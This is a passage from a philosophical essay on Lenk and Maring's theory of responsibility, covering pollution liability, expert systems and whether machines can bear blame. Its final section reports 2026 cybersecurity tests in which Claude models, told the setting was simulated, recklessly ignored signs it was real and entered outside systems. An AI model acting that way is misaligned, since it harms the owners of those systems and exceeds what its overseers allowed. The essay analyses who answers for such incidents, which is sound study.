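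Lenk and Maring say that appeals to conscience face a particularly difficult problem of motivation, because people ask what difference their own restraint would make. Their everyday example is the electricity used by devices on standby, which cost about 3.5 billion euros a year in Germany. This was only 12 cents per person per day, too little to make anyone give up the convenience of a remote control. It is also unclear whether the users or the manufacturers are responsible for the waste.

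People fail to contribute for different reasons, which call for different remedies. In *Regarding Responsibility for Land Use and Eco-systems Some Problems of Social Traps*, Lenk (2018) borrows a distinction from the philosopher Allen Buchanan. Free riders want the benefit without contributing, while people with an assurance problem would contribute but are not confident that enough others will. In the hamlet, letting everyone watch the growers fill their jugs would reassure those who doubt the others and might shame the free riders. Lenk thinks shared norms are no longer enough in a large group of strangers.

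Some conflicts over nature are easier to settle than those over air pollution. Anglers, rowers and swimmers who get in each other's way on a lake can agree to divide up the space or the hours, but polluters cannot divide the air this way.

Industry codes are meant to help a company that would go bankrupt if it alone paid for environmental protection. But Lenk and Maring point out that a code creates the same problem, because each company does best if all the others comply while it saves the money and enjoys the good publicity. They note that German industry had promised to reduce its carbon dioxide emissions, yet German emissions rose every year from 2000 to 2002. They favor a mix of measures in which companies and industry associations handle the problems that individuals cannot solve, and the state handles those that companies and associations cannot solve.

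Whether "responsibility" is a useful concept for such problems was in dispute. The journal *Ethik und Sozialwissenschaften* published Lenk and Maring's article on social traps with eighteen comments, according to the contents list for its *Jahrgang 1 (1990)*. Viktor Vanberg wrote on the limits of responsibility and the importance of rules, Karl Homann on collective problems and the paradigm of individual ethics, and Günter Ropohl on ethics in the "individualistic trap". Hartmut Kliemt's title contrasts static social traps with repeated games. In the hamlet, if the growers gave a barrel every year and could find out who had cheated, honesty might be in their interest. Distant factories whose emissions mix in the air have much less opportunity to watch one another. Lenk and Maring called their reply "Authors in the interdisciplinarity trap?"

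### Making polluters pay

Lenk looks to the law for measures that go beyond appeals to people. One is to shift the burden of proof, which he associates with Minamata, the Japanese city where industrial mercury poisoned people who ate fish from the bay. As he describes the Japanese principle, the law attributes the harm to relevant polluters nearby according to their statistically estimated contributions, and a polluter must prove that its emissions are harmless to avoid responsibility.

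Lenk likes that authorities can apply such a rule and that it gives polluters a reason to be careful. But he objects that "adjacency and guessing can never be a proof of a causal origin". He is right about proof, though the objection counts more against moral blame than against the legal rule. A rule about the burden of proof settles who loses when nobody can prove the cause. If a factory pays because it could not clear itself, the victims receive compensation, but nobody has shown that the factory caused the harm.

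The rule has a more serious weakness in the forest case. Each of the eighty factories could prove that its 1.5 units would do no damage on their own. Unless liability is based on contributions to the total, all of them would escape it. Minamata is an imperfect model for this case because a single chemical company released the mercury.

Hubig proposes that society postpone the widespread use of a new technology as long as recognized scientific simulations cannot rule out certain risks. This could prevent damage that no court could repair, but it would also delay harmless inventions.

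Joint liability suits the forest case better. Lenk considers making all the relevant companies in a region liable for the whole damage, so that an injured party could sue any of them without proving what each had done. If the damage came to 8 million euros, the forest's owner could collect it all from one factory, which would then try to recover 100,000 from each of the other seventy-nine. The law would treat independent polluters as if they were one company. This is workable for compensation, but paying the whole sum does not make a factory guilty of all the damage. Lenk also recognizes that a common liability fund could itself become a social trap, with careless members relying on careful ones, and he suggests premiums that rise with the danger each company creates.

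Under strict liability, which the European Community introduced for defective products in 1985, a victim does not have to prove intent or negligence. The victim still has to show who caused the damage, so it does little for the forest on its own. Lenk hopes strict liability will deter companies, but that depends on the sums involved. Lenk and Maring reproduce Ford's calculation for the Pinto, which put the benefit of a safer tank at 49.5 million dollars, counting 180 people burned to death at 200,000 dollars each, 180 injured at 67,000 and 2,100 destroyed cars at 700. Fitting an eleven-dollar part to 12.5 million vehicles would have cost about 137 million. A company that thinks this way will treat compensation as a cheaper alternative to safety, as Hubig also complains. Lenk and Maring add that the calculation was wrong even commercially, because there were many more accidents than Ford had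 assumed.

### Harm that nobody foresaw

Many polluters, unlike Manville's old directors, can plead ignorance, at least at first. Lenk accepts unavoidable ignorance as a moral excuse for them, as he does for researchers.

French tried to extend responsibility beyond what people intend. Under his Extended Principle of Accountability, people are also responsible for some unintended effects that they knew or should have known would occur. He further extended the principle to effects that come about through someone else's actions, if the person held responsible was willing to have them occur. Lenk doubts that this is a moral criterion, even if it would work as a legal rule for compensation.

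Paul Thompson, who treats risk as an action, objected that people can wrongly take a risk without being willing to accept the harm. A manager who releases an untested chemical into a river, confident that it is safe, is not willing to poison anyone, but Thompson would still hold him responsible for any resulting harm unless he had a good excuse. Traditional economics, as Lenk presents it, would regard the risk only as a set of possible outcomes with different probabilities, with nothing bad in the risk itself.

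Thompson's approach covers harm that a manager did not foresee in detail, but only if he could have known that he was taking some risk. A factory owner who burned coal before anyone connected the smoke with dying forests has a good excuse. His successor, who has read about acid rain, loses that excuse because he knows that the factory's emissions, though as small as before, add to a dangerous total.

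Lenk recommends great caution about dangers that nobody can yet identify, and suggests that Karl Popper's idea of piecemeal engineering may help. Popper wanted reformers to proceed in small steps so that they could notice and correct their mistakes. This is sensible advice for someone introducing a new technology, but it offers less protection against cumulative harm, in which every step is small and the damage becomes visible only after thousands of people have each taken one.

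## Expert systems and AI agents: who answers for what a machine does

Lenk was willing to hold a company responsible in addition to its members, but not a computer. He opposed the claim of Klaus Haefner, a German specialist in computing and education, who wrote in 1984 that individuals could no longer bear responsibility for a complex information system or expert system (a program that applies specialists' knowledge to a task such as diagnosing a disease), "because these responsibilities are now in systems". Bernd Beier, the president of a German society for medical computer law, called for introducing "system responsibility" (*Systemverantwortung*) at a hearing in the Bundestag, the German parliament. Lenk and Maring, who report both statements, complain that Beier did not explain what he meant by the term or how to put it into practice.

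According to Lenk, Haefner argues that nobody can follow all the branching decisions inside such a system, so no single person can be responsible for what it decides. Suppose a hospital program recommends a dose after combining 2,000 rules, which no doctor has time to check. Even if this excused the doctor, the program would not necessarily be responsible, because nobody might be. It is also doubtful that this excuses her, because she doesn't have to understand every rule to know that she is relying on a program she cannot check.

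Lenk's 1989 article *Können Informationssysteme moralisch verantwortlich sein?* ("Can information systems be morally responsible?") appeared in the computing journal *Informatik-Spektrum*. Lenk and Maring returned to the question in 2002, citing the earlier article. They say that making computers more reliable is important but that attributing moral responsibility to them would be "absurd", since computers are not moral beings and information systems are not social beings. In their view, people keep full responsibility for using or misusing these systems and cannot hand over their moral responsibility to a machine. Lenk also warned in a 1998 article that if responsibility lay only in the system, people could too easily escape it by claiming that "the system did it".

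Lenk and Maring add that their thesis "must still be elaborated". They accept part of what Beier may have wanted, since they think insurance rules for computer errors are certainly possible. For example, if 1,000 hospitals each paid 1,000 euros a year into a fund, a patient harmed by a faulty program could receive 200,000 euros without having to find out who made the mistake. But Lenk and Maring point out that insurance does not bring accident victims back to life, and they doubt it makes anyone more careful. Even with a fund to compensate patients, the hospitals would still have to decide whether the program was safe enough to use.

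### Why a company but not a computer?

The warning that doctors could hide behind a program cannot be the whole argument against holding programs responsible, because managers can hide behind their firm just as easily. For companies, Lenk and Maring answered that corporate responsibility supplements personal responsibility and never replaces it. Someone who agreed with Beier could likewise hold the program responsible in addition to the doctor.

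Lenk and Maring's other remarks about companies make the problem worse. They write that moral responsibility does not depend directly on physical properties or biological criteria alone, and their main concern about a company is how to steer its conduct. Engineers can steer a computer's conduct too, often more precisely than a court can steer a company's. If a program recommends doses that are too high for children, a programmer can correct it in an afternoon. So if being steerable were enough to justify holding something responsible, the program would qualify.

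The best reply available to Lenk is that a company's secondary action always depends on what people do. But this reply is incomplete, because a computer's output also depends on the people who wrote the program, bought it and typed in the patient's weight. If dependence on human action were enough to make something a secondary agent, the computer would be one too.

Unlike a computer, a company has members. When injured workers make a claim against an asbestos company, its members can understand the claim, feel ashamed of what the company did, argue about what it owes and vote to pay. The company can therefore respond to blame, even if none of its present directors is guilty. A program's designers and users can also respond to blame, but they are not members of the program, and blaming the program does not address them. This may be why Lenk and Maring say that information systems are not *social*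 beings, although they do not make the connection explicit.

On this reconstruction, Haefner was right that the responsibility may not belong to any one individual, but wrong about where else it might lie. The hospital that uses the program is an organization with members, and it acts partly through its equipment. If the program recommends a fatal dose, the hospital may be responsible for the death, along with any individual who was careless. Lenk can say this while treating the program only as equipment.

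Lenk and Maring distinguish human beings from other creatures by their capacity to acknowledge, consciously identify and accept responsibility. A company has this capacity only through its members. A machine that had it would not need members, so the reply's comparison with companies would no longer count against holding the machine responsible. Current AI models can write a convincing apology, but this does not show that they consciously accept anything. Lenk and Maring simply assert that computers are not moral beings. To rule out every future machine, they would need to explain what a moral being is.

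### Behavior that nobody specified

In the 1980s, people usually wrote the rules that an expert system followed. A machine learning program instead adjusts itself to many examples, and its developers often cannot predict how it will treat a new case. Its behavior may therefore no longer seem to depend on human action in the way a company's does.

But companies also do things that none of their members chose. Suppose a board of three will release a product only if it is safe, legal and affordable, and it votes on each condition separately. One member thinks the product is unsafe, another thinks it is illegal and the third thinks it is too expensive. Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the board releases the product, although every member believes it fails one of the conditions. The release matches no member's intention, but it still depends on what the members did, since they adopted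 the procedure and any two of them could have stopped it.

The same is true of much that learning systems do. For example, a program that looks for broken bones in X-rays might learn from 100,000 images, only 500 of which show children, and later miss many children's fractures. People chose the images, decided which tests the program had to pass and approved it for a children's ward, even though nobody wrote a rule that made it miss those fractures. Lenk's criteria apply to each of these people, and each could have asked how many of the images showed children.

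Older programs raised a similar difficulty. In *Attribution von Verantwortung durch Metaphernanalyse*, a computer science dissertation from Tübingen, Busse (1999) considers programs that meet their specification but prove unsuitable in a situation nobody foresaw. He thinks that responsibility always lies with human beings, but that it is difficult to say which ones. His candidates include the user, the programmer, the systems analyst, the client, the software firm and the institution that runs the computer. He says that people can sensibly call a computer "responsible" for an error, but that this need mean no more than saying a falling stone was responsible for a hiker's death.

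Busse chooses among the candidates by asking who had an earlier duty of care, since people have to answer for a result because they had that duty. This fits well with Lenk's emphasis on prevention and makes the phrase "full responsibility" more precise. In the X-ray case, the software firm might have had a duty to check the images, and the hospital a duty to test the program on local patients. A radiologist who had been told that both checks were complete would have a much better excuse than the firm or the hospital.

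Even when everyone has taken care, a well-tested program might miss one fracture in 10,000 for reasons no one can discover. Coeckelbergh (2023) asks whether any human can or should be held responsible for what an AI does when it is so opaque that its users don't know how it works. Lenk accepts unavoidable ignorance as an excuse, so he cannot hold that someone is to blame for every such error. But the hospital knew it was using a program whose individual errors it could not predict. On Paul Thompson's view, which attracted Lenk, exposing patients to that risk is itself an action people have to answer for. They may have a good answer, for instance that radiologists working alone miss three fractures in 10,000.

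"Full responsibility" should therefore mean that people may not pass any of their moral responsibility to the machine; it can't mean that someone is to blame for every harm. Lenk and Maring do not draw this distinction in their passage on computers, but without it their thesis would conflict with Lenk's own treatment of ignorance.

### Later views of machines and responsibility

When discussing opacity, Coeckelbergh refers readers to six works on responsibility for robots and AI, none of them by Lenk. Coeckelbergh and Loh do cite Lenk and Maring in *Transformations of Responsibility in the Age of Automation* (2020), but as representatives of the traditional concept of responsibility, which Coeckelbergh and Loh want to change. That concept has most of the places in Lenk and Maring's schema. It also requires the responsible party to be able to communicate, act autonomously and make judgements,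 and these abilities all come in degrees.

Coeckelbergh and Loh object that the traditional concept of responsibility depends too much on the properties of each party. People may feel almost intuitively that a self-driving car is responsible for an accident, although it lacks the properties the concept requires. In other cases, it is clear that someone should answer for something but unclear to which authority. They add that the concept was made for actions of moderate reach and fits badly with financial markets run largely by algorithms that few people understand.

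One remedy would be to keep the traditional concept of responsibility but remove the responsible person, and they mention approaches that seem to call only "the system" responsible. They reject this because being responsible means being able to answer, so there has to be someone who can, a reason Lenk could accept. They consider smaller repairs insufficient too, and argue for a "truly social-relational" concept that would give a new status to those toward whom one is responsible. They also think artificial systems should "somehow" have a place in relations of responsibility.

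Lenk would probably have resisted this last step, but his position is less traditional than their description suggests. He too treats responsibility as something people ascribe to one another, and he ascribes it to companies even though they lack the properties of a person. The disagreement is about whether a machine can be the one who answers. A passenger can ask why the car braked too late, and its software may produce an explanation. But if the explanation is unsatisfactory, she will have to turn to people or a company to repair the software, compensate her and perhaps take similar cars off the road.

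In *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, the sociologist Kropp and the child psychiatrist Renner (2026) go further in attributing action to machines. They use the term "co-agency" for action that people and machines produce together. Their example is Noah, a boy whose case they composed from current observations. He began washing his hands conscientiously during the COVID-19 pandemic and developed a compulsion. He is offered a wristband that measures his heart rate and skin conductance and gently signals when his stress rises, so that he can use what he has learned in therapy.

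Kropp and Renner point out that Noah behaves automatically, while the wristband may come to adjust its own thresholds. The therapists do not fully understand how the wristband processes its data, and it cannot detect its own malfunctions. If Noah started avoiding every situation in which it gave a signal, the wristband could strengthen the anxiety it was supposed to relieve. Kropp and Renner conclude that responsibility arises within the network rather than belonging to separate actors, whether human or digital.

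They do not hold the wristband responsible, even though their claim sounds like Haefner's. They write that people can deliberately change technology while technology cannot change itself, and that certain actors other than the AI authorize its introduction. Lenk would have agreed with them that the decisive moment is an organization's decision to use it. They also share his worry about organized irresponsibility, warning that therapists, technicians and families may each assume that somebody else is taking responsibility.

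Their proposals are weaker on this point than their diagnosis. Their seven guidelines include keeping designs open to revision and allowing therapists to disregard the sensor data. These are sensible, but if no separate actor is responsible, it is unclear who must follow them. Lenk would ask who has the power to change the wristband's thresholds and who knows how Noah is reacting. If the manufacturer has the power and the therapist has the knowledge, each has a duty to contact the other.

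Kropp and Renner draw on Lenk's general account of responsibility but do not cite his 1989 article on computers. They take the ideas of co-responsibility, preventive design and complex interactions that exceed linear thinking from his 2017 article, though all three were already in his 1998 article. In the yearbook by Mieg and colleagues, published in 2020, Lenk's chapter is about responsibility in science, and members of the Federation of German Scientists wrote the one on digital technology. Neither publication justifies crediting Lenk with a theory of machine learning.

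Some philosophers of technology also object that fixed moral rules, including Lenk's, soon become outdated, because new technology changes both what people do and what they consider right. Once most parents can see on their phones where their children are, for example, a parent who never looks may begin to seem negligent. The objection draws on the idea, which Kropp and Renner take from the French sociologist Bruno Latour, that technical devices alter people's intentions as well as carrying them out.

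The objection works better against detailed codes than against Lenk's priority rules, which hold only *prima facie* and are very general. The rule that safety comes before profit still holds after the arrival of phones and expert systems, but such rules last partly because they contain so little detail. A doctor in 1989 could compare a program's recommendation with her own judgement before giving a drug. When a program takes hundreds of steps an hour, nobody may have time for such a comparison, and Lenk's rules do not specify what would then count as adequate supervision.

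### Security tests that reached real systems

AI agents, programs that choose and carry out a series of steps toward a goal, make this a practical question. Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, the American company Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described the setting as a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

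Lenk died in 2024, so he did not apply his criteria to these incidents himself. Using them to blame any particular person would require a detailed account of who knew and did what, and the criteria can indicate what that account would have to establish.

The people who configured the tests resemble the aircraft inspectors who approved work that nobody had done. They may not have been senior, but for a short time they could have prevented the harm by checking the connection. How responsible they are depends on what they knew and could have found out. If another team had assured them that the tests were isolated, they would have a partial excuse, and that team would be more responsible.

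Lenk writes that a person is co-responsible insofar as he takes part in a system of action or can disrupt it. This includes anyone who supervised the tests and could have halted them, even if that person had no part in the configuration. But the power to halt a test is of little use to someone who cannot see what is happening. If a supervisor had to watch fifty tests at once, much of the responsibility for what she missed would belong to whoever planned her work.

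Those who commissioned the tests probably had the most power. They could delegate the configuration, but not their moral responsibility for exposing outsiders to a risk. Lenk's rule that safety comes first implies that they should have asked what would happen if the isolation failed. It does not imply that they should have called off the tests, because releasing a model without knowing what it can do is also dangerous. Anyone who knew about one of the incidents when a later test began could no longer plead ignorance.

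The finding that the models were reckless complicates the case. A human security tester whose employer had falsely told him that a target was a simulation would have a good excuse, but a much weaker one if he had ignored signs that the target was real. For Lenk, a model needs no excuse because it cannot be blamed. People built it, so those who trained and evaluated it also have to answer for its recklessness. Lenk's test for omissions supports this. If a correct configuration would have prevented an intrusion, and so would a model that stopped at the first signs that the target was real, then both failures count as causes. Blaming only the misconfiguration would therefore excuse the people who trained the model, while no one would answer for the intrusion if the blame fell only on the model.

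Anthropic itself has an external responsibility to the owners of the systems that its models entered. It owes them an explanation and compensation for any damage, whether or not it can identify an employee at fault. Strict liability would have a similar effect in law. Which employees were at fault is a separate, internal question.

By publishing its findings, Anthropic gave an account of what had happened, which is part of what Lenk and Maring mean by being responsible. But their scheme also includes someone who judges the account, and Anthropic filled that role too in its own report. The owners of the systems have a claim to an explanation but may not have the evidence to judge it. A court or an independent investigator with access to the records would be better placed to do so.
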